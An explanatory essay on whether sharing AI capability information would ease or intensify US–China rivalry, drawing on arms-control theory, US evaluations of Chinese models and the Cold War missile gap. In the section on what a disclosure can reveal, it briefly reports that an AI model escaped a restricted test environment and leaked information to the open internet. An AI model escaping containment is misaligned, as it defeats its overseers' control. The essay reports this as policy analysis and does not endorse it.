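# Would sharing information about AI capabilities calm or speed up US–China competition?

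## What the dispute is about

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in both countries treat the other's progress as a security problem. Much of that progress happens inside private companies, on computers that outsiders cannot inspect, so each government has to estimate what the other has. Capability transparency is one state's knowledge, from any source, of how capable a rival's AI systems are and how fast they are improving. One source is disclosure, meaning information about its own AI that a state or its firms choose to give the other side, publicly or in confidence. Whether more disclosure would calm the competition or speed it up is disputed, and strategists were already arguing about a version of this question, over missiles, in 1960.

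Suppose one government learns that the other has a much stronger AI model than it had thought. Something close to this happened in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with what it called particularly strong cybersecurity capabilities. According to *Claude Mythos*, ChinaTalk's digest of Chinese reactions, Anthropic said some of these skills had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave a limited version to a group of American firms for defensive work. Few Chinese commentators doubted Anthropic's claims. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that by August officials in Beijing feared the United States could use such models as a weapon against China, and asked why Anthropic denied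 China access for ordinary purposes. A Chinese model also surprised the United States. After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a system that by some accounts rivalled the best American ones, the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on any developer found to have stolen intellectual property, and a White House spokesperson spoke of innovating "to widen the gap".

People who think sharing information would calm the competition argue that a government in Beijing's position would plan for the model that exists instead of a more dangerous one it imagines. It would repair the software most at risk, ask questions through any open channel, and feel less pressure to assume that an attack is coming. Those who think sharing would speed up the competition expect a crash programme, with more chips and money for Chinese developers, more copying of American models, and in the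 extreme case an attempt to disable the model or the data centres behind it. Washington would see this response and speed up in turn.

The events of 2026 fit both arguments, both of which imply that China would be alarmed. Chinese officials wanted a "win-win" at the AI talks expected before the September summit, but they were also drawing up sanctions on American AI firms, to be used only if Washington moved first against Chinese firms. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, without alleging that anyone had used them against China, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Neither report ties new Chinese spending or training to the announcement, so it remains unclear what the alarm led to.

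### The concepts

Both arguments rest on the security dilemma. The standard treatment, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), argues that when no government stands above states, much of what they do to make themselves safer makes others less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later appraisal of the article, concludes that states with compatible goals, wanting only security, can still end up in competition and at war. Mythos fits this pattern because the skill that let it find and patch a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media library, would also let it find flaws to exploit, and a rival cannot tell from that skill whether Mythos's owner intends to patch flaws or exploit them.

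Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition poorly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entwined, and often so alike in function, that checking a limit on one would require looking into a rival's military and economic secrets. They call this the "dead zone" of arms control.

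People often confuse two kinds of stability. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to speed up its build-up, and crisis stability means that neither side sees a gain in striking first during a confrontation. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of the theory, traces the loss of both to weapons that favour the attacker, which tempt each side to strike first and make one state's precautions a threat to its neighbour. But the same information can help one kind of stability and damage the other. If Washington gave Beijing the address of every large American data centre, Chinese planners could stop guessing at the number of chips and might build fewer of their own, but they would also have a list of targets. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, saw the same problem with satellites, since the "friendly warning satellite"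 of one year might turn out the next to be "a vicious targeting aid". He even asked whether two enemies should welcome certain kinds of secrecy, because a missile that nobody can find gives neither side a reason to shoot first.

A training run is the process, lasting weeks or months, in which developers produce an AI model from data on many chips. Compute is the computing power that training or running a model takes. People count it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and they measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Compute matters here because it has a physical footprint. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes the most effective known method of building AI as training large neural networks with a great deal of computing power and data. That takes buildings, chips and electricity. The finished model, by contrast, is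 software, which its owner can copy, hide or show in part. But compute is an imperfect stand-in for what a model can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", that tests of its abilities are imprecise, and that different parties will therefore probably disagree about how it shifts the balance of power.

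A state can monitor a rival unilaterally, through satellites, spies or public sources, or cooperatively, with the rival's help, through reports, notices or inspections. Schelling's example of cooperative monitoring was radar. The curve of the Earth limits its range, but the Americans and the Russians could both see farther if each let the other build observation posts on its soil. He adds that ancient despots deliberately exchanged spies so that authentic information would get through. A Chinese official who read Anthropic's announcement was monitoring unilaterally, even though the firm had chosen to publish it, because no government had arranged the message and Beijing had no agreed way to ask about it.

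### The two positions

The case for telling a rival more comes from the arms-control tradition that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out in 1961. *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) reprints their definition, in which potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. A government that cannot see its rival's AI systems must prepare for the strongest ones it cannot rule out. The rival, which knows just as little, sees those preparations as ambition and responds in kind. Both end up building against systems that may not exist, as Americans did over the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Information that lowers the worst plausible estimate gives them less reason to build and, in a crisis, less reason to hurry. Sarah Kreps makes the modern version of this argument,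 that uncertainty about a rival drives miscalculation more than the rival's capability does. The argument doesn't depend on trust, and Schelling thought the two sides might reach an understanding more easily if they admitted their distrust.

The opposing case is that disclosure can speed up competition, in part by confirming that a rival is ahead. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Kreps, suspects that a preventive attack, meaning force used to halt a rival's AI before it matures, becomes more likely when a competitor appears to be on track to win. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk even nuclear war, above all if it were evident that the other side's AI had entered a runaway cycle of self-improvement, and a disclosure could provide that evidence. Short of war, this side argues, a country that learns of a rival's achievement knows that the same thing is possible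 and worth funding. Technical details help it catch up faster, and it may share nothing in return. When Anthropic accidentally leaked nearly 2,000 source files of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026, the security researcher Aaron Turner judged that the leak had cut the time adversaries needed to replicate an American advantage. ChinaTalk found his assessment in a Chinese op-ed.

Some people in Washington have a similar fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or extracting those models' capabilities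 for use in their own. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Few of these people oppose disclosure outright. Mueller counts transparency among the inducements that might persuade a rival not to attack, and Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. Kreps, from the other camp, concedes that a state that opens up while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Their disagreement depends partly on whether the rival had overestimated or underestimated the other side's capabilities before the disclosure, a factual question that no general argument can settle. If the rival had overestimated them, the truth is reassuring. The news of Mythos seems to have been closer to a shock, which makes it a hard case for the arms controllers. They can answer that Beijing would have found out eventually, and that it is better to learn of such a model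 from an announcement than from an attack on the power grid.

It is also unclear whether China is racing in the way the second argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, though they add that talk of a race could start one. Mueller imagines a China content to let the United States develop the technology first and then put it to better use, in which case disclosure would mostly help espionage. A proposal for openness may also be a competitive move. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage alongside disarmament and stability as a reason states seek agreements, citing the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the wars. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" presented as safety.

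### What a disclosure can reveal

Both arguments treat all information as the same kind, but a disclosure about AI can show that a capability exists, how its developers built it, where the hardware is, or what went wrong.

The Mythos announcement mainly showed that a capability exists. Such news causes most of the alarm and could provide most of the reassurance, but it teaches little technique beyond the fact that the thing can be done. A competitor trying to catch up most wants the details of how a model was built, and the argument that sharing calms competition hardly depends on those. Kreps's proposal, for example, lets governments see test results and the scale of training while architectures and training data stay private. Safety methods are the exception, since Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superhuman system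 knows how to control it.

Disclosing where hardware is located does not help anyone train a better model. It gives a rival something to count, but it also helps an attacker, since data centres, chip foundries and power plants are among the targets Mueller lists. Disclosing accidents does not help anyone build anything either. Anthropic, for example, told the public that Mythos had escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Between governments, a prompt admission of this kind might keep the other side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, the sort of "false alarm, panic, misunderstanding" that Schelling wanted enemies to prevent together. However, it would also show where safeguards fail.

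### Questions for judging a disclosure

Anyone designing or judging a disclosure needs to answer five questions in order, because each answer narrows the possible answers to the next.

1. What can the other side already see? A notice that repeats what satellites and published test results show gives little away, but it will not change many estimates either.

2. Which fear should it relieve? Fear of falling behind, fear of a first strike and fear of a misread accident call for different information. Schelling warned that only detailed strategic analysis can tell whether a given measure helps, and that the answer has little to do with whether it means more weapons or fewer.

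3. What does it give away? Information that proves good faith may also help the other side win a conflict, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. The answer can change within a year, as it did with Schelling's satellite.

4. Who hears it? Anthropic's announcement reached everybody at once. The Chinese technology press, as ChinaTalk describes it, responded with slightly grudging esteem, while the minister for state security put the model on a list of dangers. A confidential message between governments avoids some of this, but Kreps and colleagues point out that commercial developers now lead much of the most advanced work, on timelines that can differ from those of their governments.

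5. How can the other side check it? For some disclosures inspection may be unnecessary. When Schelling wrote, the nuclear powers had for some time kept to an informal pause in weapons tests, with no right to inspect one another; he thought it held because each side would probably resume testing if the other did. That sanction works only where a breach shows. An underground explosion shakes the ground, whereas a developer can test a new model in private, and nobody outside need ever know.

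## What each country can already see of the other's AI

A disclosure can change a rival's estimates only if it contains new information, and by late 2026 each government already knew a good deal about the other's AI. Nearly all of that knowledge came from unilateral monitoring, mostly reading what firms publish and trying out what they release. Washington can run many of China's best models on its own machines but has trouble judging how much compute Chinese firms can access. Beijing can read long descriptions of America's best models but can't always use them.

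### What a released model gives away

Chinese developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model and test it without the developer watching. In the summer of 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 and a technical report. The company says K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's licence lets others modify and redistribute the model, with conditions for some large commercial users.

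Such a release also helps outsiders estimate how much compute the training run used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes these estimates and labels how sure it is of each. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, it estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and labels the figure "confident". For OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights are secret, it estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure "speculative". It gives no estimate for most of Anthropic's recent models. Openness seems to matter more here than nationality, since Epoch is confident about OpenAI's one large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and only speculates about Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max. But Chinese firms publish weights far more often, so American officials end up with better estimates than their Chinese counterparts. They get them only after the run is over, and the weights don't show what data the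 developer used or how many failed attempts came first.

The leading American firms mostly sell access instead. Customers send questions and get answers, but the weights never leave the company. The firms usually publish a system card with each major model, which reports its abilities, tests and risks. The Chinese government can read it for free the day it comes out, but the developer chose the tests and ran many of them itself.

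Chinese developers may know more about American models than they could learn from system cards. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that American agencies alleged in September that Chinese developers had distilled these models. If so, the developers have also learned in detail where the models are strong, because distillation requires collecting a great many of a model's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that American firms now hide more of their models' intermediate reasoning, and that Anthropic described stronger defences in October. If those defences work, Beijing will learn less about American models.

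### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and publishes many of the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires this work, as CAISI explained in its first report on DeepSeek in 2025. These reports are the most careful public evidence of what Chinese models can do.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

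pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which works out at odds about fourteen times higher for GPT-5.5. To turn scores into time, CAISI drew trend lines through the best released models of each country, and found the Chinese line about eight months behind.

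DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against GPT-5.5's 100%, but it scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, but not towards tests they have never seen. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a later Chinese model, claims that many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they trail. It says the published scores are genuine but the model is probably narrower than its American rivals.

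CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which removes one source of bias. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, and a Chinese reader has some reason to be wary of a rival government's evaluations. CAISI's scores on one public coding test also tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in set-up.

Public US assessments of Chinese models can also come well after the models' release. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), quotes the company's market value on 17 July, so it was published a month or more after the model. By August Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model OpenAI had released in December 2025, which put it about six months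 behind. In cyber tasks it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Z.ai had published no cyber results, so Washington would have had much less to go on if CAISI had not been able to download the open weights and run the model on its own servers.

Kimi K3 got a quicker and less thorough evaluation. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before the date set for releasing its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their tests, all on cyber capabilities.

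Beijing also learns about American models from these evaluations. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes, for comparison, scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Chinese officials could not test themselves. Mythos scored 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

Politics could end CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House told CAISI in June to pause them. Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI published two reports in July, so any pause was short or partial. In August Khanna (2026), the senior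 Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. If CAISI went on testing in secret, Beijing, allied governments and the public would lose a good source, while the American government would lose little.

### Buildings, filings and share listings

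Large data centres are hard to hide. Analysts use building permits and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity a site can use, and from that roughly how many chips it can run. Construction is visible months before a site starts operating, so this is one of the few sources that give advance notice. The estimate depends on which chips are inside, though, and photographs can't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing capacity to Chinese companies, so counting buildings in China misses part of what Chinese firms use. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result. If true, the delays give Washington some indication of how much Z.ai had depended on the rentals.

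Legal filings add limited information. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the detailed technical documentation goes to regulators. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally, which the state keeps confidential. China requires public chatbot services to register with its internet regulator, which publishes the names of approved services. These lists show foreign officials that a service exists but very little about how good it is. The rules typically cover the biggest models, and most of the information they make public comes out at release.

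Stock listings also reveal companies' finances. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so CAISI could report that the company's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. These figures help show what Z.ai can afford, although the money it raises from investors may matter more than its sales.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of China's lag run from about three months to nine, and they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025. CAISI's estimates of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about six for GLM-5.2 are close to Epoch's average. Politicians' numbers vary more.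 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), while Khanna suggested in an August letter that it could be as short as three to six.

The lag in months depends on how it is measured, because developers release models in jumps. If the best Chinese model scores between two American models, the lag changes with which of the two it is measured from. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those, which is roughly what CAISI did with DeepSeek.

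Percentages look more precise but are probably a worse guide. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, reported a gap of 3% on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The official newspaper China Daily reported the 3% gap as the lowest on record. Yet only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese. By late November another widely used ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, had the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47, according to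 Tom's Hardware. An official who read both rankings within two months could conclude that China was about 3% behind or more than 25% behind.

Some of that difference is an artefact. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 when it appeared, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Since then, the index has changed its methodology in ways that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, and American firms have released stronger systems. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times, although the model had not got worse.

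A model can be much further behind in cyber skills than in general ability, so the cyber figures should be kept separate. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. In a separate test of 41 tasks, K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models succeeded on about 20. The institutes warn that K3's overall cyber score rests on that one benchmark and is less certain than other models' scores. They don't estimate the cyber lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason why a model might lag more in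 cyber.

Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. People often treat this as the gap between China and the United States because the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese, but the open category includes American models and leaves out closed Chinese ones. Other measurements on the same index suggest a longer lag. Epoch puts the average difference between open and closed models at 8 points, and its trend line for the frontier rises by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months. Releases are irregular and averages depend on the period measured, but a change of method could nearly double the single figure a negotiator has to quote.

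### What stays hidden

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test or at least read about, so they may leave out a company's strongest model.

Mythos Preview was such a model until Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, evaluated an early version in March, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the model existed for at least a week, and almost certainly longer, before Beijing could read about it. Axios judged on 5 May, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, which would mean the most worrying part of the secret did not last long. CAISI's later scores only partly support this, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on a set of hacking puzzles but much worse at building exploits.

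Anthropic's next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed a similar course. The company published a system card for them on 9 June, and two weeks later the administration was still debating how best to release them, according to Axios. By July Fable 5 was on the public rankings. So Chinese officials could read about both models some weeks before they could check Anthropic's description of either one. A government worried about AI that speeds up AI research would probably care more about how long Anthropic had been using the models internally before June, which these dates don't show.

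The American government now has a policy of seeing leading American models before they are released. By May it had agreements to test models before release with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under a framework completed in the summer, it asks the leading firms to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor reported. The firms take part voluntarily, and the White House has kept the details private even from American allies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If firms comply, Washington will know what each major new model can do at least a month before its release, when Beijing does not yet know. Washington learns nothing new about China from the framework.

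Chinese developers also hold back some releases, though the known cases are milder. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can say whether they have much stronger unreleased models. They have commercial reasons to publish quickly, but a model useful to the state might never appear on a public ranking.

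Military use is even harder to see. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo argued that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. He may be right, but American planners cannot verify this from published weights, and the Chinese army could use an open model without asking its maker. Beijing faces the same difficulty. It could read in the American press that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that the White House was then looking for ways to let agencies use Anthropic's new models. Those reports revealed an intention but almost nothing about how the agencies would use the models. Rendall and colleagues add that after a clandestine cyberattack, a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems are already compromised.

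Each country's total chip holdings are also uncertain. China's are more uncertain because official sales figures don't include rented and smuggled chips.

### Which side reveals more

Chinese firms reveal more about how their models are built, while American firms reveal more about what their models can do, especially in dangerous fields. Both do so largely by choice. Releasing open weights helps Chinese companies win users abroad who might avoid a closed product from a country they trust less. American developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, and the cards now meet some legal requirements.

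Much more information gets out of the American government than the Chinese one. Outsiders learned of the quarrel over CAISI's reports, and of the secret testing framework, from unnamed officials and from open letters by members of Congress. Nobody planned this as a message to Beijing, but Chinese analysts can read it all. Little similar information is available about what China's ministries think of American models. China presented an AI Safety and Development Institute in Paris in February 2025, and Triolo, who was there, describes a network of organisations doing advanced work on testing models. If Chinese agencies evaluate American systems as CAISI evaluates Chinese ones, they publish little of it. So Beijing has a fair idea of how Washington rates Chinese AI, while Washington has to infer Beijing's view of American AI from speeches and newspaper articles.

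Triolo expected American AI development to become so closed that other governments could no longer tell how near the leading firms were to human-level AI. The 30-day window is a step in that direction. Chinese developers could also become less open if more of them follow Z.ai in treating weights as dangerous. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| | What Washington has on China | What Beijing has on the United States |
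|---|---|---|
| Known | What released models can do, within weeks and from its own tests; the size of open-weight models and, fairly well, the compute behind them; the finances of listed firms | What firms publish in system cards; how released models perform; where the largest data centres are; much of the argument inside the government |
| Guessed | The lag in months; compute rented abroad; how much Chinese progress owes to distillation | The compute behind closed models; how far internal models are ahead of released ones; what American agencies find in tests they don't publish |
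| Unknown | Unreleased models; military use; total chips; how Chinese leaders judge the balance | Models still in training or in the pre-release window; training methods; military and intelligence use |

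## How knowledge of a rival's strength can reduce fear

Arms controllers start with a planner who does not know what the rival has. Suppose his intelligence service estimates that the rival has between 10 and 200 missiles. Preparing for 200 when the rival has 10 wastes money, but preparing for 10 when the rival has 200 could lose a war, so he prepares for 200. This worst-case planning does not require anyone to be foolish or aggressive. If the rival in fact has 10 missiles and had meant to stop at 20, it now sees a programme built for 200 and cannot tell that fear is behind it. Its planners then prepare for the worst in the same way, from a higher starting point.

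Information breaks this chain at the first step only if it lowers the highest estimate of the rival's strength. Proof that the rival has no more than 20 missiles removes the reason for building the other 180, while proof that it has at least 10 changes nothing. An upper limit is hard to prove because the rival has to show that it has no additional missiles.

The atomic bomb was built partly because scientists in America feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein lent his name to their warning, but later said that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes the remark and traces it to Newsweek in 1947.

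### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The first Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be on a "crash" basis. According to an internal CIA history (1975), the missile gap controversy began with that judgement. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, while his government withheld any information that would have let the Americans check the claim.

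Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers grew to match. One American estimate projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. Air Force intelligence usually argued for the highest figures, which helped justify building more American missiles, most of which the Air Force would operate. Gresham, in an article for Warfare History Network, writes that the armed services' guesses often took precedence over the CIA's more careful work. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, says the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the impression that Soviet rockets had made on analysts, legislators and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but its explanation is plausible.

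According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the supposed gap was between the missiles the United States then planned to build and the missiles analysts expected the Soviet Union to build. No one had ever counted more Soviet missiles than American ones.

Evidence against the guess came early, but officials took a long time to accept it. In the spring of 1960 a small group of analysts from the armed services and intelligence agencies reported that they could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site, at Tyuratam. This contradicted the standing estimate, so the agencies set up a permanent group to search again. From August 1960 the Corona satellites returned photographs of Soviet territory. In January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined the pictures with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written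 encyclopedia, the launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile were large enough to spot easily, and the two men saw none.

Even so, the agencies approved another general estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), on 7 June and did not correct themselves until September. The correction, since published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made "a sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. It also found strong support for the earlier figures on medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, so it did not reassure everybody equally. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time. Historians now usually put the Soviet number at about four, which means the forecast for mid-1961 had been at least 35 times too high.

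### Why the United States kept building

The United States kept building long-range missiles after its fear of Soviet missiles had gone, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000, counting those on submarines. This suggests that fear had not driven the programme.

Part of the explanation is timing. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in early 1961 his administration sped up the land-based Minuteman and submarine-based Polaris missile programmes before the intelligence agencies had formally corrected their figures. Large weapons programmes are hard to stop once factories and members of Congress depend on them. The Air Force also wanted several thousand Minutemen, so the eventual 1,000 may have been fewer than it would have got if the gap had been real.

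But McNamara had seen the photographs years before he settled on 1,000 missiles. In a 1967 speech he said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about *planned* Soviet forces. Missiles take years to build, so an American official deciding in 1961 had to guess what the Soviet Union would have in 1965. The satellites removed the fear of an imminent attack by showing how many launchers existed in 1961, but they showed almost nothing of Soviet plans. This partly saves the arms controllers' explanation of why states over-arm, but it also means that a count of existing weapons does not supply the information that matters most to people who write budgets.

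A less comforting explanation is that the United States wanted to be ahead as well as safe. If so, news of Soviet weakness gave it no reason to stop building, and may even have made superiority look affordable. Similarly, the White House spokesperson who spoke in 2026 of widening the lead over China might not want to build less if the lead turned out to be wide already.

The truth about Soviet missiles reassured the United States, which had overestimated them, but exposure probably gave the Soviet Union one more reason to build the missiles it had been bluffing about. In October 1961 Gilpatric said in public that the United States had the stronger nuclear force, which showed Moscow that its bluff had failed. A year later Khrushchev was putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, at least partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had about as many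 ICBMs as the United States.

The missile gap is good evidence that a country can start a build-up because it doesn't know how strong its rival is, but much weaker evidence that learning the truth can end one. It also shows that boasting about weapons is worse than silence if nobody can check the claims. The United States would have armed less if Khrushchev had said nothing about his missiles or had let Americans inspect them, instead of boasting.

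### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph the sites. The plan, known as Open Skies, would have let each side see preparations for a surprise attack. Khrushchev dismissed it as a scheme for spying.

He had reasons beyond suspicion. Soviet officials could already learn a lot from American newspapers, published maps and congressional hearings, so an equal exchange would have taught them much less than it would have taught the Americans. It would also have shown how weak Soviet long-range forces were. A government gains some protection when a rival overestimates its strength, so it may prefer not to correct the mistake, even though the rival is arming in response. Beijing might make a similar calculation about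 a formally equal exchange on AI, because the American government already leaks much more than the Chinese government does.

From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet Union without permission. According to Gresham, this improved the estimates somewhat, but they became credible only with the Corona satellites. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, and the resulting dispute wrecked a summit in Paris. They could not shoot down the satellites that followed, and over the next decade both sides came to tolerate being photographed from space. By 1972 they were relying on satellites to check the first agreement limiting their long-range missiles.

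Satellites did, without Soviet consent, part of what Eisenhower had wanted. Analysts could count launchers in the photographs, but they could not see blueprints or learn what a factory would make next year. This worked for the R-7 because its launchers were few, large and outdoors, so a photograph showing no launchers was good evidence that none were there. An AI model is a file, so a photograph of a data centre cannot show that no secret model exists.

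### When fear leads to attack

A frightened government may also choose a preventive attack over a build-up of its own. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in enough arms to shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the decision to invest perfectly, the state does not start a large programme, because it knows that doing so would provoke a war, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapons before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq, which no longer had the weapons programmes that Washington feared but had never convinced the Americans of that.

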